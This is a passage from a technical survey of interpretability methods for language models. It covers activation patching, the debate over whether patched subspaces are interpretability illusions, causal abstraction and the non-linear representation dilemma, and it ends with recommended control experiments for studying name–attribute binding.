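| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 80 | 19 | 4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 89 | 64 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 1,000 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 8,000 | 46 | 16 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 87 | 55 | 8 |

So editing activations along a probe's directions can change a model's answers about bindings, and in the smaller model this works quite early in training. Xun's null result clearly doesn't hold for every variable, but the two studies don't contradict each other, since their tasks and the sizes of their edits differ.

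If a probe finds the right answer when the model gives the wrong one, the model's last step might be losing that answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on 193 errors made by the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the model's scores for the candidate answers, and found no detectable difference in accuracy. This gives no sign of a loss at the last step, but the test is weak because the decoders were right on only 14% and 18% of the errors.

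Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that correcting an error by moving activations along a direction doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that direction. The same problem affects patching.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Suppose a network turns every input x into the activation (c, d, e) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2d + e. The output doesn't depend on c, and d is always 0, so the output is x and comes entirely from e. For example, the input 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1, while the input −1 gives (−1, 0, −1) and the output −1.

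Now take the first activation as the original and the second as the source, and patch only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The original's component along v is 1/√2 and the source's is −1/√2.
2. The patch adds the difference, −√2, times v, which is (−1, −1, 0).
3. The patched activation is (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

This is the source's answer, and the patch works for any other pair of inputs too. Half of v lies along c, which has no effect on the output, and the other half lies along d, which never varies between inputs. The difference in c between the two inputs determines how far the patch moves the activation along d. A researcher who had found v by searching for successful patches might wrongly conclude that the network stores x along v.

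Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built this network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* to illustrate what they call an interpretability illusion. In their terms, c is causally disconnected and d is dormant. Replacing both c and d with the source's values gives (−1, 0, 1), but the output stays at 1. If the network used information stored in c and d, copying all of it should work at least as well as copying part of it.

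They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John in which the model suppresses the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether "John" came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to attend to "Mary". The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Its hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, but the next matrix reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. Information can vary freely in those dimensions, as it does in c.

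The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search to train one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so it should have made the model answer "John". One column below shows the percentage of the right name's logit lead that the patch removed. At 100% the names are tied, and above that the wrong name leads. The other column shows how often the patch changed the answer.

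| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part of that direction that has an effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, only the part that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

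Patching a single direction in the MLP removes nearly half the lead, although replacing the entire activation slightly increases it. Most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that can't affect later layers. In the residual stream, all three patches work. The trained direction there also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

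Testing on new material doesn't protect against this problem, which Makelov and colleagues found even on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A randomised MLP has learned nothing about names, so the search for a direction must have created the route.

### Whether it is an illusion

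In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for the directions Makelov et al. describe. (This is not the Wu who studied variable chains.) They regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because, in their view, a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. When they repeated the search, patching changed 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

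They also object to measuring the lead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the patch has halved the lead without changing the answer. This is correct, but the model's average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and halving it reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three patches of this strength together would reverse the answer.

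Wu and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that the test that marks the MLP direction as an illusion would also reject e in the small network, even though everyone agrees that e holds x. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part with no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), transfers a fifth of the effect and gives 0.6 in the example instead of −1.

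This calculation depends on leaving the shorter vector at its own length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. If we stretch (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch transfers the whole effect and the output is −1. Stretching removes the discrepancy here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy worse.

However, the stretched version of the test doesn't work in this network either, because v passes it too. The output is a single number, so a patch along the only direction that affects it always transfers the complete answer. The network is too small to show whether the test works in an MLP that writes to 768 dimensions.

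A change of coordinates supports their broader point. Let p = c + d and q = d − c. The output is then p + q + e, which equals x − x + x for an input x. In these coordinates, the network has two copies of x that cancel and a third that doesn't, and patching v changes p. Nothing in the network's mathematics favors e over p as the place where x is stored. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of useful signals that happen to cancel. In a transformer, the new coordinates would also have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

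We also can't dismiss v just because no input produces the patched activation (0, −1, 1). Patching e alone gives (1, 0, −1), which no input produces either.

Both sides agree that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to GPT-2's normal answer. They disagree about whether it is a mistake to count a direction as a finding when it can carry a signal but normally doesn't. It is a mistake if the claim is about how the model answers ordinary questions.

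This problem is less likely to affect experiments that edit the residual stream using average differences, such as the original label exchanges, than those that search for a subspace inside one component. The subspaces for sets of letters in the algebra model came from such a search in the output of an attention layer. Their accuracy is nearly perfect, so the objection about weak effects doesn't apply, but they could still work through a dormant route.

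### What it means to run an algorithm

Patching experiments often rely on causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a few variables, such as the label in the question and the answer. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of these variables, and a map ω translates edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

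τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted edit i, where L is the network, H is the algorithm and Run gives the values that result from running it. In other words, editing the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding edit to the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

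*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this account to an old problem in philosophy. If any mapping from physical states to program states were allowed, almost any object would implement almost any program. Requiring the mapping to match the effects of edits is stricter, because the mapping must also hold under conditions that did not occur. But the result still depends on which mappings the researcher allows.

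One of their examples compares two systems with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The first computes B₁, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal. Its output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The second system computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, then computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output. It has no separate variable for whether the last two inputs are equal.

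We can still recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the first system has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. The second has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which differ, so the recovered B₂ is 0, matching the first system. Changing only B₁ in the first system corresponds to changing both D₁ and D₂ in the second. Whether B₂ is "really" in the second system depends on whether we count that joint change as a single edit.

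Wu and colleagues likewise expect complex networks to have several abstractions that are all fully correct. A perfect score therefore shows that an algorithm predicts the effects of the tested edits, but other algorithms may predict them equally well. The same holds for the ABA task, where networks with and without attention both reached flip rates of 100%.

### A map that does the network's work

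Distributed Alignment Search uses only rotations to map activations to an algorithm's variables, so it can only find information in linear subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm, under assumptions they consider fairly weak. These include that different inputs produce different activations (input-injectivity) and that the later layers can produce every output from some activation (output-surjectivity). Their definition of a match also requires the algorithm and the network to agree on unedited inputs.

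The result is plausible because the map can act as a lookup table. If every text produces a different activation, the map can list the text behind each activation and the value of each of the algorithm's variables for that text. After a swap, the map has to turn the new values back into an activation, and it can return one from which the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. This works for lookup by label, for exclusion, and even for implausible algorithms, and in each case the binding happens in the map.

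Sutter and colleagues first trained non-linear maps on small networks that decide whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. The first layer had been easier to match to the tested algorithms than later layers when the maps were linear, but this difference vanished with more flexible maps. With those maps, even networks with random weights exceeded 80% accuracy.

In Pythia models tested on the sentences about Mary and John, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even when the models were randomly initialised. The smallest trained models could also be matched to the algorithm, although they can't do the task. This is possible because the measure only scores patched runs. As training progressed, simpler maps could achieve a perfect match, so the complexity of the required map seems to reflect something the network has learned.

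Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Using linear maps avoids the trivial matches but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly. Flexible maps could find those concepts, but would also find algorithms that the network doesn't implement. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a given gain in accuracy.

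Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction as an account of computational explanation, also recognise that loose mappings allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. For binding, this would mean fitting a map on some names and sentence patterns and testing it on others. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entry for a new text.

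Generalisation to new names is probably not enough to show that the network itself binds names to attributes. A flexible map trained on thousands of texts might learn the matching rule and then work on new names. This could happen even with a network whose random weights only preserve which words occurred where. A match with a trained network is therefore informative only if the same method does much worse on an untrained one.

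### Controls for a binding experiment

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that seems to read the owner of "tall" from the activation at that word. The texts should vary order of mention and ownership independently, for example by using "the former" and "the latter", and the test texts should contain new names and attributes. A control probe trained on owners shuffled within each order of mention would show how much order alone explains. The same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the probe's success comes from attention mixing earlier words into the activation, which happens even without training. A plot that places labels on a grid should also be tested on cells that the researcher left out of the fit.

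If the researcher then finds a subspace whose exchange makes the model assign "tall" to Bob, the exchange should be compared with three others:

- patching the entire activation of the same component
- patching only the part of the subspace that later layers can read
- patching a subspace found by the same search after randomising the component's weights

If the model normally uses a subspace, that subspace should pass the second test, and the search in the third test should fail. The first test needs more care, because a whole activation may also contain information that counteracts the change. It would help to calculate which directions affect the attention heads that find the attribute, and to check that activations from ordinary texts vary along those directions.

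Erasing the subspace can mislead in the same way as patching it, so it isn't a safe substitute for these tests. In the small network, removing the component of (1, 0, 1) along v leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, as we would expect if v stored x.

To claim that the model follows a particular algorithm, the researcher should choose the type of map in advance and fit the same type to an untrained network and to a rival algorithm. Lookup and exclusion are suitable rivals because they give the same output when two labels are exchanged but different outputs when one label is replaced by an unused one. The researcher can fit the map on exchanges and then test it on an unused label without refitting it, since a flexible map that was refitted could match either algorithm.
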